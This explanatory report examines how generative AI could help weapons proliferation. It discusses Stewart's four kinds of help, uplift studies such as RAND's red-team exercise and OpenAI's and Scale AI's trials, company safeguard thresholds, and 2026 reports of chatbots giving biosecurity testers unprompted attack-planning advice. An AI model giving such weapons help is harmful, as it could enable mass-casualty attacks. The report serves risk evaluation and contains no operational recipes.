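# How Generative AI Could Contribute to Weapons Proliferation: Knowledge, Troubleshooting, Engineering Design and Production

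## What does it take to build a weapon, and where could software help?

Weapons proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the means to make them, to states or groups that lacked them. Writers on nuclear policy often use the term more narrowly. Montgomery notes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that it commonly refers to additional states acquiring nuclear weapons. The wider sense covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, as well as conventional weapons such as firearms, explosives, missiles and armed drones. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. "Weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) is an older label that usually covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

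Generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, became a proliferation concern because it can explain science and write working code for anyone who asks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and weapons uses. A machine tool that cuts turbine blades can also cut missile parts, and the chemistry that a model teaches students can also apply to weapons.

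### Five stages

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), divides the making of a weapon of mass destruction into five stages. Research and development covers the basic science and its application up to pilot scale, and draws chiefly on information and trained people. Acquisition means obtaining source materials, equipment and a place to work. This takes money and secrecy, because governments license or watch many of the goods. Production means making the material or components in quantity. Weaponisation turns the product into something usable, and includes design, assembly, testing and, for a chemical or biological agent, keeping the agent stable. The last stage, delivery, is getting the weapon to its target.

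A new brewery goes through much the same sequence. The founders settle on a recipe, buy grain and tanks, learn to brew a thousand litres that taste like the first twenty, package the beer so that it keeps, and ship it. A better recipe doesn't help a brewer whose large batches spoil. Bajema and Zarka argue that a weapon maker also has to master every stage, and that each stage requires a different mix of skills.

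The hardest stage depends on the weapon. For a nuclear weapon, it is obtaining and processing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, which takes an industrial effort. Biological weapons depend on living organisms, which are difficult to grow, stabilise and keep effective. A chemical programme needs large quantities of precursor chemicals and people who can handle toxic products safely. The VCDNP study does not cover conventional weapons, but it notes that they are typically much easier to acquire, use and control, which is one reason violent groups tend to prefer them.

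A weapons programme needs effective organisation as well as materials and know-how. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists institutions able to build and manage a very large construction project among the prerequisites of a nuclear programme. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied the former American and Soviet biological weapons programmes and the smaller efforts of South Africa and the terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. She concluded that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee a weapon, and that the way managers organised the work could advance a programme or hold it back. Secrecy also hindered programmes, since people who must hide their work cannot share knowledge freely.

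Trade in parts can also expose a secret weapons programme. Montgomery describes how the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani who supplied uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, dealt in centrifuges that all used the same parts. Intelligence agencies learned to recognise the parts, and in 2003 they tracked one consignment from the factory to the ship that carried it.

Bajema and Zarka argue that today's AI can act directly on a step in weapons development only if someone has first turned the relevant part of the world into data, as biologists have done with the genomes of pathogens, or has put a formerly manual process under computer control. They add that AI could also help less directly, through machines that already link the digital and the physical, such as 3D printers, drones and gene synthesisers. Ian Stewart's framework distinguishes five pathways of AI assistance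 by the kind of help given rather than by the stage of weapons development.

### Tacit knowledge

A welding manual can specify the current, wire and torch angle, but a learner who follows it will still make bad joints for a while. An experienced welder watches the molten pool and listens to the arc, and often adjusts the torch before knowing why. Keeping a cell culture alive is similar. One technician may keep cells healthy for months while another following the same protocol loses a flask every few weeks, and neither can quite explain the difference.

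Skill of this kind, which people learn by doing and which written instructions convey poorly, is called tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who brought the idea into the study of science, said that "we can know more than we can tell". Its counterpart, explicit knowledge, is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy impersonally, a definition that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie.

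The belief that missing tacit knowledge slows weapons programmes rests largely on nuclear history. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the best-known case. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with Stalin's highest priority and some of the most sophisticated physicists in Europe, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the wartime project, although several of its scientists had worked on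 the American bomb.

The Soviet case does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, as the two sociologists partly concede, because a country wrecked by war also had to build a plutonium industry. Dennis offers a cleaner comparison. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, and although its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the first, their first two tests failed. The comparison is still imperfect, because the Livermore designers were also trying out new materials and techniques. Dennis also cites Pakistan. If news reports are right, China gave it bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, yet Pakistan seems to have gone hardly any faster as a result.

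Borrowed knowledge can even slow a weapons program. The centrifuge plans that Khan stole from a European consortium were incomplete and inaccurate, and didn't explain the designers' choices. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a simpler type on their own. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine before it switched to the stolen design.

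None of these programmes stopped because it lacked tacit knowledge. Dennis calls tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper", because a programme without it fails more often at the start, spends more on trial and error and finishes later. The cases also come mostly from states that wanted dependable weapons. Mackenzie and Spinardi say nothing in their research rules out a crude nuclear device, built reasonably quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

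A task can also come to require less tacit knowledge. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard laboratory method for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory relied on the one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and users now need training on the machine. So the barrier that historians describe is real but can be lowered, and software might help lower it.

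### Generative AI, predictive AI and agents

Most current AI is built with machine learning. A developer supplies data and specifies the desired output, and an algorithm derives the rules from patterns in the data, whereas in traditional programming a person writes the rules. Bajema (2024), in *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, broadly divides these AI tools into predictive and generative. Predictive AI answers a question that its developers fixed in advance, such as whether a photograph contains a cat, what a house will sell for, or whether a card payment looks unusual. Generative AI produces new material that resembles what it learned from, including text, computer code, images and sound. The large language models behind chatbots are generative.

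A good predictive tool requires plenty of curated data about the exact problem, which a company or government often keeps to itself, and if the question changes, the developers have to start again. A generative model is ready to use, free or for a small fee, and users can ask it questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. But it is less reliable, because it can answer the same question differently each time, and some of its answers are fluent inventions, known as hallucinations. The distinction between the two is rough. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, combines both approaches.

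A model by itself returns an answer. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses software tools, such as a web browser, a memory store or a program that runs code. Developers call the software that connects these tools to the model "scaffolding". Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a shelf bracket will bend too far under a load of books. A chatbot can explain the formula and write a short program, while an agent can also run the program, fix any errors, and try thicker brackets until the calculated bend is small enough. The engineer still has to make the bracket and test it under load.

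Agents are improving quickly, at least at software work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks they can complete doubles roughly every seven months. METR, which measures such progress, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of task a model completes half the time has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Neither figure measures how fast AI is improving at laboratory or workshop tasks, where a failed attempt wastes materials and days instead of a few seconds of computing.

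### Who is building, and what AI adds

The same answer from an AI model helps some people more than others. A lone novice has no training or colleagues. A specialist, such as someone with a chemistry degree, can judge advice in one field but may know little about the other stages of building a weapon. Organised groups can pool money and skills, but they also have more people who might talk or make a mistake. States have laboratories, budgets and sometimes classified data, and the better-equipped ones can build their own AI models.

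Bajema and Zarka expect non-state actors and poorer states to rely on public generative models and commercial predictive tools. Hallucinations hinder novices most, because it takes expertise to notice that a plausible instruction is wrong. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI for basic technical questions probably couldn't carry out the answers, and those they surveyed expected the greatest risks from people who already had expertise and resources. These views are informed opinion from 2025, not measurements. Developers were less sure about novices when they added their safeguards that same year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

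Ideally, one would measure uplift, the gain in a user's success, speed or scale with AI compared with the same user without it. Suppose 40 apprentices try to weld a joint that passes inspection. Half have manuals and a search engine, and the other half have those and an AI model. If 4 of the first 20 succeed and 9 of the second 20 do, the success rate is 20% without AI and 45% with it, an uplift of 25 percentage points. A model could answer every question on a welding exam correctly and still give no uplift if the manuals were already enough or if the apprentices' difficulty was with physical technique. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help to less skilled people, and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI extends what experts can do. The comparison with and without AI works for both.

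Uplift concerns capability, or what someone could do, which is separate from intent, or what they choose to do. Bajema and Zarka complain that writing on AI and biological weapons tends to blur the two. Historical cases support the distinction. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries whose nuclear weapons programmes never got past exploration, apparently in large part because they lacked a clear motive to continue. Bajema and Zarka observe that harmful information in biology has become easier to find over the past three decades, yet few non-state actors have moved from interest to action.

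How reassuring this is depends on the actor. A government's motives change slowly and leave traces that other governments can study. Individuals are far more numerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. If one in a million of them wanted to build a weapon, that would be about a thousand people, though nearly all of them would still lack the materials, money and hands-on skill.

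## How does the pathway framework divide the risk?

*A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (Stewart, 2024) sorts the risk roughly by the kind of help a person might want from a language model: an explanation, a diagnosis, a drawing or a finished part. Ian Stewart, who headed the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote it when much of the work on AI and weapons concerned biology and chemistry. He wanted a scheme that would also fit nuclear weapons and missiles. Making a nuclear weapon involves steps as different as mining ore and running a reactor, so he listed the kinds of output that a model could contribute to any production process. He calls the paper a first attempt and says that a fuller assessment would have to examine each technology separately.

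The paper gives one specialist's assessment of GPT-4 and similar tools as of February 2024, and it reports no experiments. Stewart warned that the tools' limitations might disappear quickly.

### Stewart's five pathways

The simplest pathway is brainstorming a production process. A model breaks the process into steps and identifies the materials, equipment and expertise involved. Stewart thought this information was probably already in books and on the web, so a model would add little, and restricting such answers would be disproportionate in most cases. This conclusion depends heavily on the information being public, which Stewart considered only probable. Even if it is all public, an outline can save someone weeks of reading, and Stewart did not try to measure that saving.

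In the technical assistance pathway, the user already has a process that isn't working. The user describes the problem, or uploads images, video or log files (a machine's automatic records of its operation), and the model diagnoses it. Stewart judged that models could already diagnose problems from text logs, and that diagnosis from images and video might soon be feasible. He also noted that export controls cover technical assistance with weapons-related and dual-use technologies, so helping a foreign national through a model could breach them.

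Stewart identified simulation code as one of the areas where models were most likely to help. Engineers who develop missiles or reactors calculate airflow, flight paths or the movement of neutrons before they build anything, and language models are trained on vast amounts of code. He expected models to serve as a convenient interface to existing simulation software in the short term, and thought they might make the specialist software unnecessary in the longer term. VCDNP's *Generative AI and Non-Proliferation* (2024), a summary of a seminar that Stewart gave the same month, mentions only the longer-term possibility. The difference matters because an interface still leaves the physics to software that engineers have tested for years.

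Stewart judged that models appeared incapable of producing functional engineering designs. His example was the paper's cover, a picture of a control room in which an image generator had written gibberish. This is weak evidence because, as Stewart points out, engineering design differs from artwork in having to account for physics. A model can also define a part's shape in code without drawing a picture. Stewart did think that a model might one day design a working aircraft engine, and that if such an ability emerged, preventing the design of weapons components should become an urgent priority.

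The last pathway is sending components for manufacture. Stewart saw no present risk here because models couldn't yet design real objects, but he thought links to manufacturing services would seem inevitable once they could. This pathway doesn't always depend on a model's ability to design, though, because a user who already has a drawing needs help only with placing the order.

### Four kinds of help

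Engineers simulate a part, revise its design and simulate it again, so this report combines simulation and design into one category. That leaves four kinds of help: knowledge retrieval (which Stewart calls brainstorming), troubleshooting (which he calls technical assistance), engineering design, and production.

"Troubleshooting" is also a clearer name than "technical assistance", which in export control law includes instruction, training and consulting. Explaining how a process works could therefore count as technical assistance even if nothing has gone wrong. However, merging simulation with design into a single "engineering design" category can hide differences in what models can do. In 2024, Stewart thought that models showed promise at writing simulation code but could not design a working part.

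| Kind of help | What the model must do | What the user must bring | What the physical world must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge retrieval | Find, combine and explain existing information correctly | A sensible question, and enough background to notice a wrong answer | Nothing until the user acts on the answer |
| Troubleshooting | Infer a likely cause from incomplete evidence and suggest a change | A process already under way, accurate observations, and the skill to make the change | A failed part or batch to examine, then material and time for another attempt |
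| Engineering design | Produce shapes, specifications, control software or simulations that respect physics | Clear requirements, and the judgement to check the result | Measured properties of real materials, and a test of the finished part |
| Production | Turn a design into machine instructions or an order, and act through other software | Money, access to a machine or a service, and often the final assembly | Machines, material, people to run and inspect them, and delivery |

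Someone who has read about milling but never used a machine can ask a model for any amount of explanation, but can't use it for troubleshooting because they have no flawed part to photograph. A good diagnostic model therefore mostly benefits people who have already started and have the necessary materials and equipment.

### The screening questions

Stewart also proposed questions to keep in mind when judging any of these uses. The paper announces four and lists five:

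1. Can the model produce any relevant output at all?
2. Does it have a new role, or does it repackage what people can find online?
3. Would it be reasonable and proportionate to expect developers to prevent the output?
4. Do legal restrictions, such as export controls, prohibit the output in some or all circumstances?
5. How practical is it to control the output, given that anyone can download some models and run them privately?

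Assessors use the questions about relevance and novelty to judge what a model adds, and those about proportion, law and practicality to decide what to do about it. An output could be new and dangerous but almost impossible to control, so a finding that control is impractical does not mean the output is safe.

Novelty is the hardest of the five to judge. For Stewart, it includes whether a model holds tacit knowledge and can pass it on, which he regarded as an open problem. He also judges novelty against what is already on the web. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which model abilities call for safeguards, has a similar test but defines novelty more broadly. OpenAI closely tracks an area of risk only if, among other things, the harm is "net new", meaning that existing tools would not let that actor cause it at that scale and cost. A harm can therefore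 count as new because it has become cheaper to cause, or because less skilled people can now cause it. A model that only reorganises public information would fail Stewart's test but might contribute to a harm that passes OpenAI's.

The baseline date also matters. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures assistance against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. If an assessor instead compared each new model with what was online the month before, every release might look like a small step because the baseline would already include the previous model. A fixed date captures the combined increase across releases, but testing against it becomes harder over time because few people now work with only the tools of 2021.

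### A flawed bracket

Stewart's example of technical assistance is someone who cuts a metal part on a computer-controlled machine and asks a model about flaws in the finish. Suppose the part is an aluminium bracket for a bicycle rack, and one face has evenly spaced ripples.

The machinist might first ask what causes ripples on milled aluminium. This is knowledge retrieval, since any good machining handbook has the answer. The usual cause is vibration between the cutter and the metal, which machinists call chatter. It can come from a cutter that sticks out too far, a loose clamp, a thin wall that flexes, or an unsuitable cutting speed.

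The machinist then uses the model for troubleshooting, uploading a photograph and the machine's settings. The ripples appear only near the top of a thin wall, where the metal is furthest from the clamp, so the model suggests that the wall is flexing and proposes a lighter final cut. The machinist has to cut another bracket to test the suggestion, and the result is new evidence for the next question.

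If lighter cuts don't help, the bracket itself may need to change. In the engineering design pathway, the model writes a short program to estimate how far the wall bends under the cutter, then adds a rib to stiffen it. In the production pathway, the machinist gives up on the old milling machine and has an agent send the revised file to a machining service, compare prices and order the bracket.

The diagnosis gets mixed results on the screening questions. It is loosely relevant, because advice on chatter applies to almost any milled part, including parts of weapons. It is partly new, since no handbook discusses this particular bracket, though an experienced colleague could have given the same advice. Preventing it would be disproportionate, because a model that refused would be useless to honest machine shops. Whether the law restricts it depends on facts the photograph doesn't show, such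 as what the part is for and who is asking. Control would be impractical where the machinist runs a downloaded model on a private computer. It would be little easier on a company's own service, because the bracket's appearance doesn't show whether it is for a weapon.

The production request differs on practicality because the order passes through a business that sees the file, takes payment and needs an address, so someone besides the developer could check it. Two requests about the same bracket can therefore call for different treatment, which would be hard to see if an assessor classed both as "help with machining".

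### Dividing by stage or by actor

Bajema and Zarka instead consider what AI could do at each stage for each type of weapon, in the VCDNP study that the previous section used for its five stages from research to delivery. This reveals bottlenecks that Stewart's list of kinds of help would miss. For nuclear weapons, they think that AI could help design and manufacture components but cannot produce fissile material. A project could therefore wait years for material even if a model were excellent at design. For biological weapons, they expect most of the benefit in early research and much less in weaponisation, which has few civilian applications and so offers little data to learn from.

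The stage view also covers more than making the weapon. Stewart limited his pathways to production processes, but the experts whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed saw the most immediate threats in disinformation and operational planning. Although the survey was small, with 17 to 53 answers to most core questions, it is a reason not to treat Stewart's list as complete.

A stage label is less useful for deciding what to do. "AI could help with production" might refer to a chatbot that explains why a batch failed or to predictive software that adjusts a machine thousands of times a day. A developer could train the chatbot to refuse, but the predictive software may have no connection to a public chatbot, and its owner's main decision is whom to sell it to. Troubleshooting also occurs at nearly every stage. The brewer from the previous section might need it when a trial batch or a full tank sours, or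 when bottles burst in the warehouse.

AI companies tend to divide the risk by actor. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set its "High" level at meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats, and its "Critical" level partly at enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the same split in OpenAI's concerns that ChatGPT Agent might teach beginners or make experts more effective. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds and another for actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic has since reworded the second threshold, which it describes as a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change,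 the newer threshold depends on whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

Dividing the risk by actor makes it possible to estimate how many people a model might newly enable and what they would still lack. But organisations define the actor labels differently. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by Amazon researchers, excludes people with a completed chemistry degree from the chemical part of its experiment because they have too much expertise. A chemistry graduate could therefore be the typical beneficiary under Anthropic's threshold but ineligible for the Amazon-led test.

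The actor view also works badly when the model carries out most of the work itself. OpenAI's Critical level can also be met if a model connected to tools and equipment could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. This condition specifies no actor, and it is much closer to Stewart's pathway of sending parts for manufacture than to a comparison of novices and experts.

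Stewart's framework has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It specifies what a model has to be able to do, so a tester knows whether to set a written question, supply a photograph of a failed part, or ask for a working design. It also applies across weapons, since diagnosing a bad surface finish takes much the same ability whatever the part is for. This is useful because weapons misuse extends beyond CBRN. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, treats conventional weapons as a separate category. But the framework includes little about the user and doesn't account for which step the model helps with. Excellent advice about a bracket would fall under the same heading as excellent advice about the hardest part of a programme.

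A study can combine several of these divisions. Gupta and colleagues did so, noting that Stewart's framework did not extend to a randomised trial with people. They fixed the actor as a person with little relevant training and had participants write attack plans covering several stages. One group used a model from the start, while the comparison groups had a conventional search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed a material gain from the model only for radiological weapons, although experts rated some instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert teacher's.

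They also separated help in writing a plan from scratch, which they call generative uplift, from help in improving an existing one, which they call revisionist uplift. To measure revisionist uplift, they let people who had planned without a model revise their work with one on a second day. No group revised without a model, so some of any improvement may have come from the extra day. Revising a plan on paper is also not troubleshooting in Stewart's sense, because the participants had no failed process to observe. The study barely covers troubleshooting or production.

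*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "pathway" differently, to mean a chain of events that leads from a hazardous model to an injury. It also describes each AI risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional and whether humans or AI systems cause it. Under this scheme, CBRN risk is intentional, human-caused and linear. These labels help to compare weapons misuse with other risks, such as the gradual loss of human control over AI, but they are too broad to distinguish a chatbot's explanation from an agent's order to a factory.

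### Where the pathways overlap

The four kinds of help overlap. A question about ripples on aluminium is knowledge retrieval, but it becomes troubleshooting if the user attaches a photograph. The most workable dividing line is whether the answer depends on evidence from the user's own process. Troubleshooting can also lead to a design change, as it did with the bracket's rib, and an engineer may simulate a part to find out why the real one failed.

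Control software falls between design and production. The program that guides a milling cutter contains the shape of the part, so it is a kind of design, but loading it into the machine is the first step in making the part. A developer that let models help with design but not with production would have to decide which category such a program belongs to.

AI agents make the overlap more obvious. After one instruction from the machinist, an agent could read the handbook, examine the photograph, add the rib and order the bracket in a single session. The machinist would have fewer chances to notice a mistake. Anyone counting cases of misuse would have to decide whether to count the session as one case of production or one case of each kind.

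## Does a model tell a weapons maker more than books and search engines do?

A home brewer who has only made ale wants to try a pale lager. A search engine will find a recipe in seconds. It will also find the yeast maker's temperature range and the water company's analysis of the local supply, but only if the brewer knows to look for them, and the brewer still has to work out what they mean together. The recipe mentions a "diacetyl rest", which takes another search to explain. No web page covers this brewer's cellar, which never gets colder than 14 degrees.

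A language model can do four things with existing information: find it, combine scattered pieces of it, explain it to a beginner, and answer follow-up questions. It helps least with finding information, because search engines already do that well unless users can describe a thing but don't know its name. It may help more with combining information, since a search engine returns documents and leaves the reader to reconcile them. A textbook explains its subject at one level, but a model can restate the same passage for someone who stopped studying chemistry at fifteen. It can also answer follow-up questions, for which a beginner would otherwise need a teacher or a patient friend.

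### The argument from public information

Stewart's argument that a model's outline of a production process adds little has three steps:

1. Books and the web probably already describe the process.
2. A model repackages what it learned from such sources.
3. Repackaging public information adds little to what a person could already do.

Stewart leaves the third step implicit, but the conclusion depends on it. The step is plausible for someone who reads scientific papers easily but doubtful for other people, who may need help using public information, just as many people pay an accountant even though tax law is public.

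One reply to Stewart is that having a model synthesize information saves time. How much this matters depends on what is delaying the project. Three weeks less reading won't finish a project sooner if the equipment takes six months to arrive, though it might keep someone from losing interest and giving up.

Critics can also object that a beginner doesn't know what to ask. Sometimes the beginner lacks only a word. The brewer who tastes butter in the beer can describe it to a model and learn that the compound is called diacetyl. It is harder when the brewer has never wondered about the water, because a model then helps only if it raises the subject unprompted and gets it right.

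### Two studies from early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which people play the adversary, run for the research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had one of two language models from summer 2023. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models, so these were not teams of novices.

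Four biologists scored the plans for biological feasibility and four security specialists scored them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two scores as a geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is lower than an ordinary average when the scores are uneven. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37 instead of the ordinary average of 2.88.

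The plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and the internet-only plans averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored in the range labelled satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not usefully help someone plan such an attack.

However, the exercise compared four teams with eight, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The published t-value implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. That is wide, given that the typical plan scored about 3.5.

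Refusals also make the result harder to interpret. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary search. A team using that model said that it "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the literature. A team using the other model, which answered more freely, thought that checking its answers might cancel out the benefit.

RAND added three more teams, all with access to a model, to see what prior knowledge contributed. Two of them had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and they came last and third from last of the 15. The 2023 models evidently did not make up for what these people didn't know to ask, but there was no similar team limited to the internet, so how much the models helped is unknown. The third extra team consisted of experts in language models and scored highest. According to its chat logs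 and interviews, the biological part of its plan came from careful reading of academic papers, not from the model. Its first place is also uncertain, because its plan did not go through the final round of adjudication, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The company randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage from idea to use. Graders who didn't know which participants had used the model marked the answers out of 10.

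With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. The model also didn't save time. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes with or without it, though tasks that short leave little time to save.

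These results don't establish that experts benefit more than students, because the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. The students were also older and better educated than the company had planned. Even the gain in completeness may partly reflect length, since participants with the model wrote longer answers and people who search the web don't write down everything they find.

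OpenAI also looked through the participants' search histories. Technical papers, even on quite dangerous agents, were easier to find than the company had expected. This supports the first step of Stewart's argument, at least for biology.

The two organisations interpreted their inconclusive results differently. OpenAI thought that an unrestricted GPT-4 might improve experts' access to information, whereas RAND saw no meaningful increase in risk. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the limitations of both studies made them more useful for designing better research than for settling the question. Both studies also tested models from 2023, which is now another reason for caution.

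### Stronger models, larger gains

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes a much better case against Stewart's third step. The study was mainly by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and "in silico" means done on a computer. The researchers gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of difficult questions and computing tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition they had web search without AI, and in the other they could also use a range of leading models available by mid-2025.

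Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 0.413, novices without them scored 0.104, and experts who had the internet but no AI scored 0.310. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

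This large effect is hard to reconcile with the view that repackaged information adds almost nothing, but it comes from few people. Ten participants from non-science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between the two conditions, while the other 47 mostly did one computing task each. Some participants already had experience testing language models, unlike an ordinary beginner.

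In one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, the models did not help. Participants scored 0.582 without them and 0.534 with them, a statistically negligible difference. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper for this task, and they suspect that it therefore tested reading more than literature searching. If they are right, much of the models' advantage elsewhere came from finding and combining sources, and less from explaining a text the user already had. The evidence for this is thin, because participants' instructions lacked a required section, some models refused to answer, and nobody had given the models the paper.

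Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help (35%), ahead of information retrieval (25%) and error detection (12%). But in an analysis of their written responses, access to models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points and had no significant effect on how often participants explained things independently. A language model classified the responses for that analysis, and the 95% interval for error correction ran from about 6 to 67 points, so the analysis doesn't show conclusively which kind of help mattered.

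The tests also gave every novice a well-formed question, so they measure how well someone with a model can answer and provide little evidence of whether a beginner would have thought to ask. RAND's open-ended planning exercise came closer to testing that, but it used models that are now three years old.

Google now puts AI-written summaries above its search results, so Zhang and colleagues had to direct the control participants to a tab without them to keep AI out of the comparison. Models and the web were easier to tell apart when Stewart compared them in 2024.

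The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to Zhang and colleagues' view than to RAND's. It accepts that much of the relevant information is already online, but finds that models let novices reach it and put it in context faster than they could by searching alone. It also says that controlled studies and new tests suggest that models help substantially more with weapons development than the internet does, but calls for larger studies to confirm this. Its evidence includes a developer's trial in which models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

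Results also vary by weapon. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain only for radiological plans. All these experiments scored answers or plans, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial in which novices carried out procedures by hand.

So Stewart's conclusion no longer holds as a general rule. The models of 2025 helped novices with written biology tasks a good deal more than web search alone did. But a public dispute in 2026 centred on whether the better answers bring anyone closer to a weapon.

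### The experts' transcripts and the companies' replies

In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared with it (syndicated in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). The experts were alarmed that the chatbots had offered planning advice as well as facts.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested an unreleased model for an AI company he could not name. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the newspaper. Another scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, had received an 8,000-word answer. He found mistakes in it but believed it could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

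Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all maintained that the chats lacked the necessary detail. In the Times, Google's spokesperson said the company's biologists had reviewed chats from an earlier Gemini model and found the information publicly available and not harmful. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic argued that producing plausible-sounding text is very different from giving someone what they would need to act. OpenAI said one exchange did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. News summaries tend to reduce these replies to a single line. For example, SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that all three companies said the output reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

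Google's and Anthropic's defences need different evidence. Google's concerns whether the answers contain anything new. It is essentially Stewart's argument and has the same weak third step, because every fact in an answer can be public even when selecting and ordering those facts would have taken a reader weeks. Anthropic's concerns whether the answers are enough for someone to make a weapon, and it could be correct even if a model had produced something new. Testing it would mean observing what people can do with the answers, which a transcript can't show.

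Relman's remark is the best support in the article for the claim that a model can raise questions the user hadn't thought to ask. But he is a specialist who asked informed questions and could recognise a good answer, so his experience doesn't show that a beginner would have got as far.

The transcripts have other weaknesses as evidence. The people who chose them wanted to raise an alarm, nobody compared them with what the same experts could have found by searching, and the newspaper withheld details that might help an attacker. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins found some of the suggestions creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The virologist Gustavo Palacios doubted that an amateur could carry out the work and worried more about experienced people.

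The Star's experts saw more danger from skilled users, while Zhang and colleagues measured large gains among novices. Both can be right, because people who start at 5% accuracy have a lot of room to improve but may still be unable to use what they learn.

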